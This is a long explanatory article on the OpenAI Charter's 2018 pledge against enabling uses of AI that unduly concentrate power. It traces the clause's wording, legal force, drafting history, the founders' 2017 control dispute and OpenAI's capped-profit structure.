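# OpenAI's Charter pledge not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power

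## What the sentence says and where it stands in OpenAI's legal structure

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, and a nonprofit still controls it, although a for-profit business now does most of its work. In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of principles that is still on its website. In it, OpenAI promised to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate ...". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

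That commitment, the "power clause", is the second half of a sentence. In the first half, OpenAI promises to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit. The sentence is under "Broadly distributed benefits", the first of the Charter's four headings. The only other paragraph under that heading begins "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI then predicts that it will need substantial resources, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

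The other three headings deal with safety, research strategy and cooperation. Under "Long-term safety" OpenAI undertakes to do the research that would make AGI safe and to spread it among other developers. This section also contains the stop-and-assist clause, which says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Under "Technical leadership" OpenAI explains that an organization worried about AGI should still build it because advocacy alone would not be enough. Under "Cooperative orientation" OpenAI promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 meant publishing most of its research. It warns that safety and security concerns will reduce that publishing later.

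The power clause on OpenAI's website in June 2026 matches, word for word, the copy in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018). Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the Charter's principles to a statement for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018. By June 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, had published a separate set of principles, *Our principles* (2026), but the Charter's text had not changed.

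### The sentence phrase by phrase

"Any influence we obtain" is conditional. OpenAI had no AGI to deploy in 2018, and it promised only that any influence it gained over AGI's deployment would serve everyone. Whether this condition also limits the pledge against enabling harmful uses depends on how the sentence is read. It can be read as two separate promises, one about influence and one about enabling. It can also be read as a single promise with two purposes, in which case OpenAI must avoid enabling harmful uses only so far as it has influence over AGI's deployment. The first reading fits the text better, because a comma separates the two parts and the second part covers ordinary AI, which influence over AGI's deployment would do little to affect.

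"Avoid enabling" commits OpenAI only to not supplying the means of concentrating power. It does not commit OpenAI to stopping other people from concentrating power, or to resisting them when they do it with somebody else's technology. OpenAI could supply the means by selling access to a model, releasing code or publishing a method that others can copy, among other ways. Clark's testimony that month gives some idea of OpenAI's thinking. He wanted developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". That norm concerns foreseeable misuse, and the Charter has no equivalent guidance on how likely a bad use must be before OpenAI counts as enabling it.

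The word "uses" limits the promise more than any other word in it. A use is something a person or organization does with a system, so owning shares in OpenAI or sitting on its board is not a use of AI in any ordinary sense. Summaries often omit the word. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, describes the Charter as a commitment to avoid "harm or power concentration", which broadens the promise from uses of AI to power in general.

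The phrase "AI or AGI" widens the clause further. The mission and the first half of the sentence concern only AGI, and people disagree about when AGI will arrive or whether it already has. That disagreement hardly affects the power clause, which also covers systems that fall short of AGI, including every product OpenAI has sold.

"Unduly" is the hardest word to interpret. It implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, which must be so because almost any useful technology gives its users an advantage over people without it. But OpenAI did not say how to measure undue concentration or who would judge it. Power might be undue because there is too much of it, because someone gained it by fraud or force, or because nobody can hold its owner to account. A company that wins most of a market by selling a better product might fail the first of these standards and pass the second. OpenAI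 was more exact in the stop-and-assist clause, which gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the power clause as a pledge to avoid uses that "harm humanity and concentrate power", which omits "unduly" and replaces the "or" that makes undue concentration a separate ground from harm.

### Four questions the sentence leaves open

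AI can concentrate power through what its users do, the money it earns, control over the developer's decisions, and unequal access to the technology. OpenAI did not say which of these it meant, so a reader applying the clause has to decide.

Deciding who may use the technology is difficult because the same system can serve opposite ends. Clark told Congress that the methods that diagnose tumors from x-rays can also train systems to surveil or target individuals. OpenAI now has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) asked the company to reveal whether the nonprofit's safety committee had reviewed it. An army is already powerful before it buys a model. Whether the model makes that power undue depends on how the army uses it and who supervises the army, and the seller may see little of either.

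The for-profit company that OpenAI set up in 2019 limited its investors' returns. Since October 2025, shareholders have held ordinary stock and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all share proportionally in any growth in the company's value. One of them is the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets had reached $167 billion by December 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's systems came to do much of the world's paid work, its private shareholders could become extraordinarily rich and gain influence through their wealth. But the pledge covers only uses of AI, and paying dividends is not a use of AI.

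The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 raised the question of who makes the decisions at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, recounts that the nonprofit's board removed him as chief executive and director, and that the company reinstated him after a wave of support from "virtually all of OpenAI's employees". Too much power can equally be seen in the handful of directors, whom no shareholder or voter had chosen, or in the chief executive, whom the board had the legal right to dismiss but could not keep out.

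Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that a special class of share would leave the Foundation in control of the business's board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. But the two boards have largely the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the business's board.

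The question of access arose in March 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model but withheld the technical details, citing both competition and safety. *Unduly concentrating power* (Boucher, 2023) discussed that decision alongside the power clause, which it quoted in full. The Charter partly supports the decision, because OpenAI had warned there in 2018 that it would publish less. But the reasons OpenAI gave then were safety and security, not competition.

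### Whether the clause limits customers or OpenAI itself

The clause can be read narrowly, as limiting what OpenAI lets other people do with its systems, or broadly, as also limiting the power that OpenAI may gather for itself.

The verb and its object both support the narrow reading, since people normally enable somebody else, and OpenAI promised not to enable "uses". So does the neighboring paragraph, which makes a separate promise about conflicts of interest. OpenAI would have had less need for that promise if the power clause already governed its own money and motives.

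OpenAI's later arguments only partly fit this reading. In their 2025 letter, its lawyers warned of a risk that AGI would end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" that lacked a charitable mission, and they named Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and Google among the competitors outspending OpenAI. They presented concentrated power as a threat from rivals that a well-funded OpenAI would prevent, but they did not cite the power clause. They were also worried about who would hold AGI, which is a much broader concern than what customers do with it. Because OpenAI treats possession of AGI by others as a danger, it needs to explain why its own possession would be different, and its lawyers pointed to the nonprofit's mission and control.

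The best evidence in the sentence for the broad reading is that it makes no exception for OpenAI's own uses. The company runs its own models and can use them to write software, do research or influence the public, just as a customer can. It would be odd for OpenAI to promise to refuse a customer some application but keep the right to carry it out itself. The heading also supports this reading, since benefits cannot be broadly distributed if the developer keeps most of them.

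OpenAI has also said that its own incentives need checking. In its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company explained that a cap on shareholders' returns kept it from trying to "capture value without bound", and that the nonprofit could override for-profit interests. This is good evidence that OpenAI once accepted limits on its own power, but weaker evidence about the power clause, because the part of the Charter that the post mentions is the stop-and-assist clause.

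Neither reading fits the text perfectly. The text most naturally covers everyone's uses of OpenAI's systems, including OpenAI's own. A critic has to stretch the word "uses" a long way to include profits, share ownership or the makeup of the board. Those complaints are better based on the Charter's next paragraph, which contains a duty to humanity and a promise about conflicts of interest, or on a different document.

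### The Charter, the certificate and the attorneys general

That document is the certificate of incorporation, which creates a corporation and states its purpose. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, more than two years before publishing the Charter. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), submitted to California's charity regulator, includes a copy. The stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolved, its remaining assets would go to another charity or to the government. The 2015 certificate has no counterpart to the power clause. In *An Open Letter* (2025), the campaigners at Not for Private Gain quote an April 2020 amendment that made the purpose "to ensure that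 artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The two documents differ in legal force. A corporation may not act against its certificate. The open letter from lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees argues, based on Delaware case law, that any action that clearly threatens a charity's stated goals is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers). The Charter is a public statement of how OpenAI means to pursue its purpose. It has gained some legal weight because other documents refer to it, notably the company's agreements with its investors and the conditions that California and Delaware set in 2025. But it did not create the corporation, and on its own it gives nobody an obvious right to sue.

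Journalists have confused the Charter with the certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often call a "charter". California's agreement with OpenAI uses the word in both senses, with "OpenAI Charter" in one paragraph and "PBC Delaware charter", meaning the certificate of the for-profit business, in another. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes the "private gain" sentence from the 2015 certificate and calls its source "the charter", which is correct in the lawyers' sense. But Ghaffary and Nayak, in *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*, a Bloomberg report of April 2025, attributed the same sentence to the charter "published in 2018", which does not contain it. The error can affect how people read the power clause, because a reader who thinks the Charter rules out private gain will suppose that OpenAI settled who receives the money.

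Tax filings contain a third text, a short mission statement that nonprofits report to the federal government. It is separate from the Charter, so rewording it does not change the Charter. Willison compared the filings year by year and showed that OpenAI has reworded the statement repeatedly. In 2018, for example, OpenAI dropped a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities.

The Charter's phrase "fiduciary duty" is a legal term. A fiduciary holds power or property for another's sake and must put that person's interests first. Directors of an ordinary company, the usual example, owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. A charity's directors owe them to its purpose. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit board owes duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". These duties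 come from Delaware law and the certificate of incorporation, so they would exist without the Charter. They apply specifically to the nonprofit's directors, whereas directors of the for-profit business, a public benefit corporation, must generally balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects.

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors to enforce its duty to humanity, and under its original bylaws the directors were its only members. Its beneficiaries are everyone alive, a group too large and vague to sue. American law gives the job of enforcement to a public official. In Delaware this is the attorney general, who represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity".

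California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. State law makes that office responsible for supervising charitable trusts, including charities incorporated elsewhere. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* cites *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, for the attorney general's power to investigate a charity's transactions and enforce the trust on its assets. Both attorneys general can sue the nonprofit over how it manages the business. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, that power is useful only while the nonprofit controls the business, because otherwise the nonprofit could not carry out a court order.

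Private plaintiffs have a harder time. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI for breach of charitable trust. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

If an attorney general sued, the case would depend on the purpose stated in the certificate, and the power clause would matter mainly as evidence of what that purpose means. Not for Private Gain noted that Delaware courts look outside a certificate only when its words are ambiguous, while California courts will consider outside evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably have. "Benefits all of humanity" is vague enough that a lawyer in either state could offer the power clause as evidence that OpenAI itself did not consider undue concentration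 of power a benefit.

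## How the Charter was written, 2015 to April 2018

A lawyer who offered the power clause as evidence of OpenAI's purpose would want to show what its writers meant by it. Most of what is known about their intent comes from Musk's lawsuit, which made the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court exhibits with messages that OpenAI published in its own defense. Both sides chose these emails to argue about money, control and nonprofit status, and neither had much reason to look for drafts of the Charter. The collection therefore covers the quarrels before the Charter in much more detail than how it was written.

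### The fear of Google in 2015

OpenAI began as a response to Google, which had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would be paid like startup employees.

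A month later Altman described the aim as "individual empowerment", a distributed future that he thought was the safest. In the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The founders dropped the panel, but their plan still had the difficulty that they wanted to spread AI's power widely while expecting a very small group to decide how.

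The closest known forerunner of the power clause dates from 8 December 2015, three days before OpenAI's launch, as Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement. In Musk's draft, OpenAI would spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". About an hour later Altman replied with a shorter draft in which AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk's "overly" works much as "unduly" does in the Charter, but both men were writing about who would hold AI, while the power clause is about what people do with it.

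Their remedy in 2015 was to give the technology away. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, explained the reasoning in March 2016 in draft answers for a fact-checker at Wired magazine. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk made a similar point to his chief of staff that April, after a newspaper columnist asked for a comment. He said they had created OpenAI because the wise course was to make sure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He had DeepMind in mind. Two months earlier he had told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

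The founders had already begun to doubt that openness was the remedy. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI code openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

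This exchange may explain why a worry in 2015 about who holds AI had become, by 2018, a promise about how people use it. A laboratory that gives everything away has no say over who uses its work. Once it keeps some of the work back, it has to decide who may use it and for what, and a promise about "uses" begins to make sense. This is an inference from the order of events, since nobody in the emails draws the connection.

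### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI might build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, and that with enough funding it could set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published while it was fighting Musk in court, says everyone agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk did not deny having supported one. He complained that the for-profit arm later overshadowed the charity, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) from the trial.

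They disagreed about who would control it. Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and later asked for less, but "it always was a majority", according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. In messages of 4 September 2017, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, put Musk's demand at 50 to 60 percent. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. at his direction.

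Musk's description of the plan was milder. In an email to Sutskever that month he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three between them. The board would then grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". At that size he expected to have about a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum. According to PBS, he confirmed in court that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats.

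On paper, one man's control would have been temporary, because the board was supposed to expand and dilute his power. But no new director could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block an appointment. Someone who had filled four seats could therefore have stopped the expansion, and his colleagues would have had to trust him not to.

Brockman and Sutskever were less opposed to Musk's control than later accounts suggest. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what the two men were still considering. They could accept his having nearly full control at first, provided he spent enough time on the company. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement "to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Power over the company had to be shared after two or three years, whatever happened to the three men in the meantime. Musk replied within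 minutes that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

The negotiations continued for three more weeks. On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman had also signed. Sutskever and Brockman said they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, because taking success seriously had seemed hubristic. They wrote that the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. He had argued that their freedom to leave was their best protection, but they disagreed, because once a company was on track to build AGI it would matter more than any individual who left.

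In the best-known passage, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one at Google, and they applied the same argument to Musk. They said it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design one that avoided the possibility.

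In the same email they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiations and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner. OpenAI quotes the lines about Musk in its narrative, but the questions for Altman appear only in the full text of the email below it.

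Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Altman and Brockman gave more details in testimony in 2026, but both were defendants with good reason to present Musk as power-hungry. Altman told the jury that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, Fortune (2026) reported. He also recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Brockman testified that Musk stormed around the table on learning that he would not have control, and that Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Zilis's notes are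 better evidence on the central point, that no one person should control AGI, because she wrote them at the time, for Musk, and said that she was not advocating any of it.

### Whether the dispute explains the power clause

The power clause may have been a response to the September 2017 dispute over concentrated power. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who took part in that dispute, were still in charge when OpenAI published the Charter less than seven months later. Two of them had recently written that avoiding an AGI dictatorship was part of OpenAI's goal.

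But the Charter does not mention the subjects of the founders' dispute, which were shares, board seats, the chief executive's job and how long one man's control would last. It also omits the principle, which Brockman and Sutskever had already put into words, that no one person should have absolute control of AGI. OpenAI could have given Musk everything he asked for in 2017 and still published the power clause unchanged.

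The founders handled the question of control separately and informally. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, describes a private pact in which Altman would become chief executive and would resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that he had received the title in exchange. The pact addressed the fear of a dictator much more directly than anything in the Charter does.

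Musk's and Altman's drafts of December 2015 show that the fear also predated the dispute. The events of 2017 probably sustained the fear and may be why it still appeared in the Charter, but they do not explain the form it took.

Two other developments fit the form of the pledge better. In February 2018 OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published a report on how criminals and other malicious actors could repurpose AI, so people at OpenAI were thinking about harmful uses only weeks before the Charter appeared. OpenAI was also raising money. On 25 March Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on a way for four or five large corporations to invest in return for a capped profit, and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". A promise about concentrating power would matter for customers that want early access to AGI. No email links either development to the clause, so the case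 for both rests on timing and subject.

OpenAI's executives also discussed getting countries to compete to fund the company, according to another New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Clark recalled that Brockman wanted to set up a "prisoner's dilemma" in which refusing to pay would become dangerous. A policy adviser named Hedley was aghast at the idea of selling such a technology to Vladimir Putin, and the executives abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. The quoted passages give no date, so the plan may have come before or after the Charter. Either way, some employees objected strongly to selling AGI to the highest bidder, which is close to what the power clause rules out.

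### Who proposed which part

When OpenAI introduced the Charter in April 2018, it said it had refined the strategy described there over the previous two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. That period began in spring 2016, well before the quarrel with Musk, so OpenAI's account does not single out the quarrel as the Charter's origin.

The most useful document from the drafting period is an email that Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018. Musk had written that day that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with plans for hardware, hiring and fundraising, and listed what OpenAI had to do to keep the "moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool. Several items on his list resemble parts of the Charter.

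| Part of the Charter | Earlier evidence | Person linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Power clause | Draft announcement, December 2015: AI's power "not overly concentrated" | Musk, for the 2015 phrase only |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Email, January 2018: "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" | Brockman |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Private notes seen by the New Yorker | Dario Amodei, who argued for it |
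| Public goods | Email, January 2018: "public good to the research community" | Brockman |
| Less publishing in future | Email, January 2016: less openness as AI comes closer | Sutskever |

The sentence about fiduciary duty has the clearest origin, because Brockman's wording is so close to the Charter's. He may not have written the final version, though, since he could have been repeating a phrase his colleagues already used. His list covers staying a nonprofit, working on safety, advising governments and serving other researchers, but it does not mention concentrated power. Perhaps he thought a duty to humanity already included that, or perhaps somebody else added the power clause.

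Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and left in 2020 to found Anthropic. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's investigation, reported that his notes from his years at OpenAI show that he advocated what he called the "merge and assist" clause. The notes are good evidence that he pushed for the provision but weaker evidence that he wrote it. They are also his own account, and he now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. Brockman had expressed a similar view in the January email, saying that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI.

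Amodei, whose part in shaping the Charter is the best documented, seems to have cared more about its stop-and-assist clause than about its pledge on power. He clearly regarded the stop-and-assist clause as the heart of the Charter, and he put it at the top of a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. When he found that Microsoft had gained the power to block a merger, he said, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". He surely didn't mean the figure literally, but the remark suggests that he gave the power clause little weight.

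The trial did not settle who wrote which parts of the Charter. Wang reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about OpenAI's "original charter", Brockman replied, "I think it is still accurate". He was talking about the mission to serve humanity, not about authorship or the power clause. In the released emails, the reported testimony and the published accounts of Amodei's notes, nobody names the person who wrote the power clause.

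The earliest full text is a draft that Altman emailed to Musk on 2 April 2018, saying that OpenAI planned to release it the following week. The power clause was already in its final wording, so any argument over "unduly" or "uses" had ended by then. OpenAI later replaced "assiduously" with "diligently" in the promise to minimize conflicts of interest. It also removed "creative" from the definition of AGI, which in the draft meant systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. Without that word, the definition covers most paid work of every kind, which changes what the mission is about. The deletion makes little difference to the power clause, which covers "AI or AGI".

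Musk had left OpenAI in February, although Zilis had to remind him in late March to send a formal resignation from the board. He replied "Sounds fine" to Altman's draft in under an hour. It is the only response in the collection from outside OpenAI. A two-word reply is weak evidence, but he would probably have said more if he had taken the power clause as a rebuke for his conduct in 2017.

### How OpenAI presented the Charter in April 2018

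At least some of the Charter's first readers passed over the power clause. Packt Hub, a technology news site, called the document an important step toward a wider discussion of AI ethics. It went through the four headings and summed up "Broadly distributed benefits" as a claim that OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity, without mentioning concentrated power. The article focused on the danger of a race to AGI without time for safety precautions, and on OpenAI's warning that it would publish less. Its main doubt was about OpenAI's strategy of building AGI itself, not about who would gain power from AGI. It questioned whether an organization could work at the cutting edge of AI and also take part in conversations about safety and ethics.

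Clark's appearance before Congress on 18 April brought the Charter to a more important audience. He introduced OpenAI as "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company". His three main requests were for more discussion between the government and AI researchers about ethical norms, more money for AI education and retraining, and better measurement of AI's progress.

Clark offered the Charter as an example of the norms he had in mind. He argued that traditional controls did not seem to work for AI because it is software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. He therefore wanted developers to agree first on standards of conduct, which could later become "templates for law". He said companies should find it easier and more acceptable to commit publicly to such standards, as OpenAI had just done. In his account, the Charter was a voluntary commitment that might lead to regulation,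 and he did not suggest that anyone outside OpenAI could enforce it.

He said little about concentrated power outside the attached text. The dangers he described were faked videos of politicians, automated propaganda, better hacking tools and cleaning robots converted to deliver bombs. All are harms that a malicious person might cause with widely available technology. He came closest to warning about concentration when he said that some regions had gained far more than others from recent technology, and that the resulting economic inequality was feeding political extremism.

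Clark also asked for things that are in some tension with the power clause. He presented his proposals as a way for the United States to lead the development of AI, and he expected its government to use the technology in law enforcement and national security. An American lead and better-equipped police would both concentrate power to some degree. Clark may have thought this legitimate because an elected government would be in charge, but he did not say so.

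He also did not mention that OpenAI was looking for investors. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and it had said in the Charter that it expected to need substantial resources, so the omission was not a false statement. But on 23 April, five days after the hearing, Zilis told Musk that Altman wanted to start a first round of fundraising within four to six weeks, through an unusual subsidiary that would cap investors' returns.

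## How OpenAI gave the pledge legal and financial form, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced the subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It therefore designed a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, anything above the limit went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit stayed in control. Altman later recalled wanting "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

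In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever referred to the Charter three times but never to the power clause. The dangers they listed were badly specified goals, malicious people, and an economy that grows without improving human lives. The capped-profit company therefore should not be described as OpenAI's way of carrying out the clause, but it did settle for a while who gets the money, who decides, and who gets access, all of which the clause leaves open. Brockman had raised much the same questions at a House hearing in 2018, and answered, "We think it belongs to everyone". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes his answer.

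### Control by the nonprofit

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who share the profits but do not manage it. The nonprofit was OpenAI's general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, so nobody could buy control by investing. OpenAI later added more companies to this structure. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. The capped-profit company was by then OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of it, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

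The nonprofit's control would have meant little if it had owed investors the highest possible profit. OpenAI addressed this in the operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company must be run and binds its members. The main provision was that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and colleagues, 2025, a follow-up to the open letter).

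The power clause is one of those principles, so this provision was probably the closest OpenAI came in these years to giving the clause legal force. The managers could have refused a sale that would have unduly concentrated power, and an investor would have had little ground to complain about the lost profit. Altman had described the Charter similarly in December 2018, saying that its writers had discussed things they "wouldn't be willing to do no matter how much money they made" and had published it so that the public would hold them to it.

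The public was not a party to the operating agreement, however. The provision protected managers who put the Charter first, but it was much harder to use against managers who did not. Investors had no financial reason to object to a profitable sale, whatever its effect on the distribution of power. Enforcement was therefore left to the nonprofit's board, with the attorneys general who supervise charities as a backstop. An attorney general relying on the power clause would have had to show that a deal concentrated power "unduly", a term OpenAI had not defined, and that the directors had breached their duty by allowing it.

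To make sure investors and employees knew the terms, OpenAI put a large purple box at the start of their paperwork. They signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". On the day of the announcement, a Hacker News user asked why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, the form it took in 2025. Brockman replied that OpenAI had needed to "custom-write rules" on a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns, and full control by the nonprofit.

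Another rule allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors or employees. The board had eight members in March 2019, so no more than three could have had stakes. Three of the eight (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. Reid Hoffman was one of the five outsiders, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors. The foundation's investment would not necessarily have enriched him, but it connected the board to the investors.

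The rule could keep a director with a stake from voting on a payout, but it could not ensure that the board knew what the company was doing. According to the New Yorker's investigation, quoted by thezvi, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Tasha McCauley, an outside director, heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left a meeting. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "just kind of completely ignored". The board had full legal control of the company at the time, but it depended on the chief executive to tell it when something needed its attention.

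### The profit cap

OpenAI agreed in advance with each investor on a cap on returns. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later as the risk fell. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit.

| Total earned by a $10 million stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
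|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap had no effect until investors' money had multiplied a hundredfold, which very few investments ever do. TechCrunch called it "rather high" and reported that the nonprofit would spend the excess on educational programs and advocacy. OpenAI defended the cap by saying that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. In a podcast interview that April, Brockman said that AGI could be worth orders of magnitude more than "any existing company". On that assumption, the nonprofit would get almost everything, as the bottom row of the table shows. If OpenAI became only a very successful software company, the investors would keep all of their gains.

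The cap could plausibly have mattered. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, an investor who bought in when the whole company was worth $3 billion would have reached the 100-times limit when it was worth $300 billion, which *Not for Private Gain* gives as OpenAI's valuation in April 2025. By then, the limit was already less firm than it looked. The Economist had reported in 2023 that the cap would rise because of a rule change.

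Microsoft's expectations give some idea of the terms for later investment in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The target may not have been a cap, but it is consistent with OpenAI's promise that later multiples would be lower. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in court in May 2026, and GeekWire reported his comment that the return could just as easily have been zero.

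The cap was an odd way to prevent concentrated power, because it limited how many times over an investor could be repaid but not the total amount. Microsoft, already one of the largest companies in the world, had a target of only seven times its money, but that came to $92 billion. A first-round investor with $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about the power that wealth brings, it could have limited the total that any one investor received.

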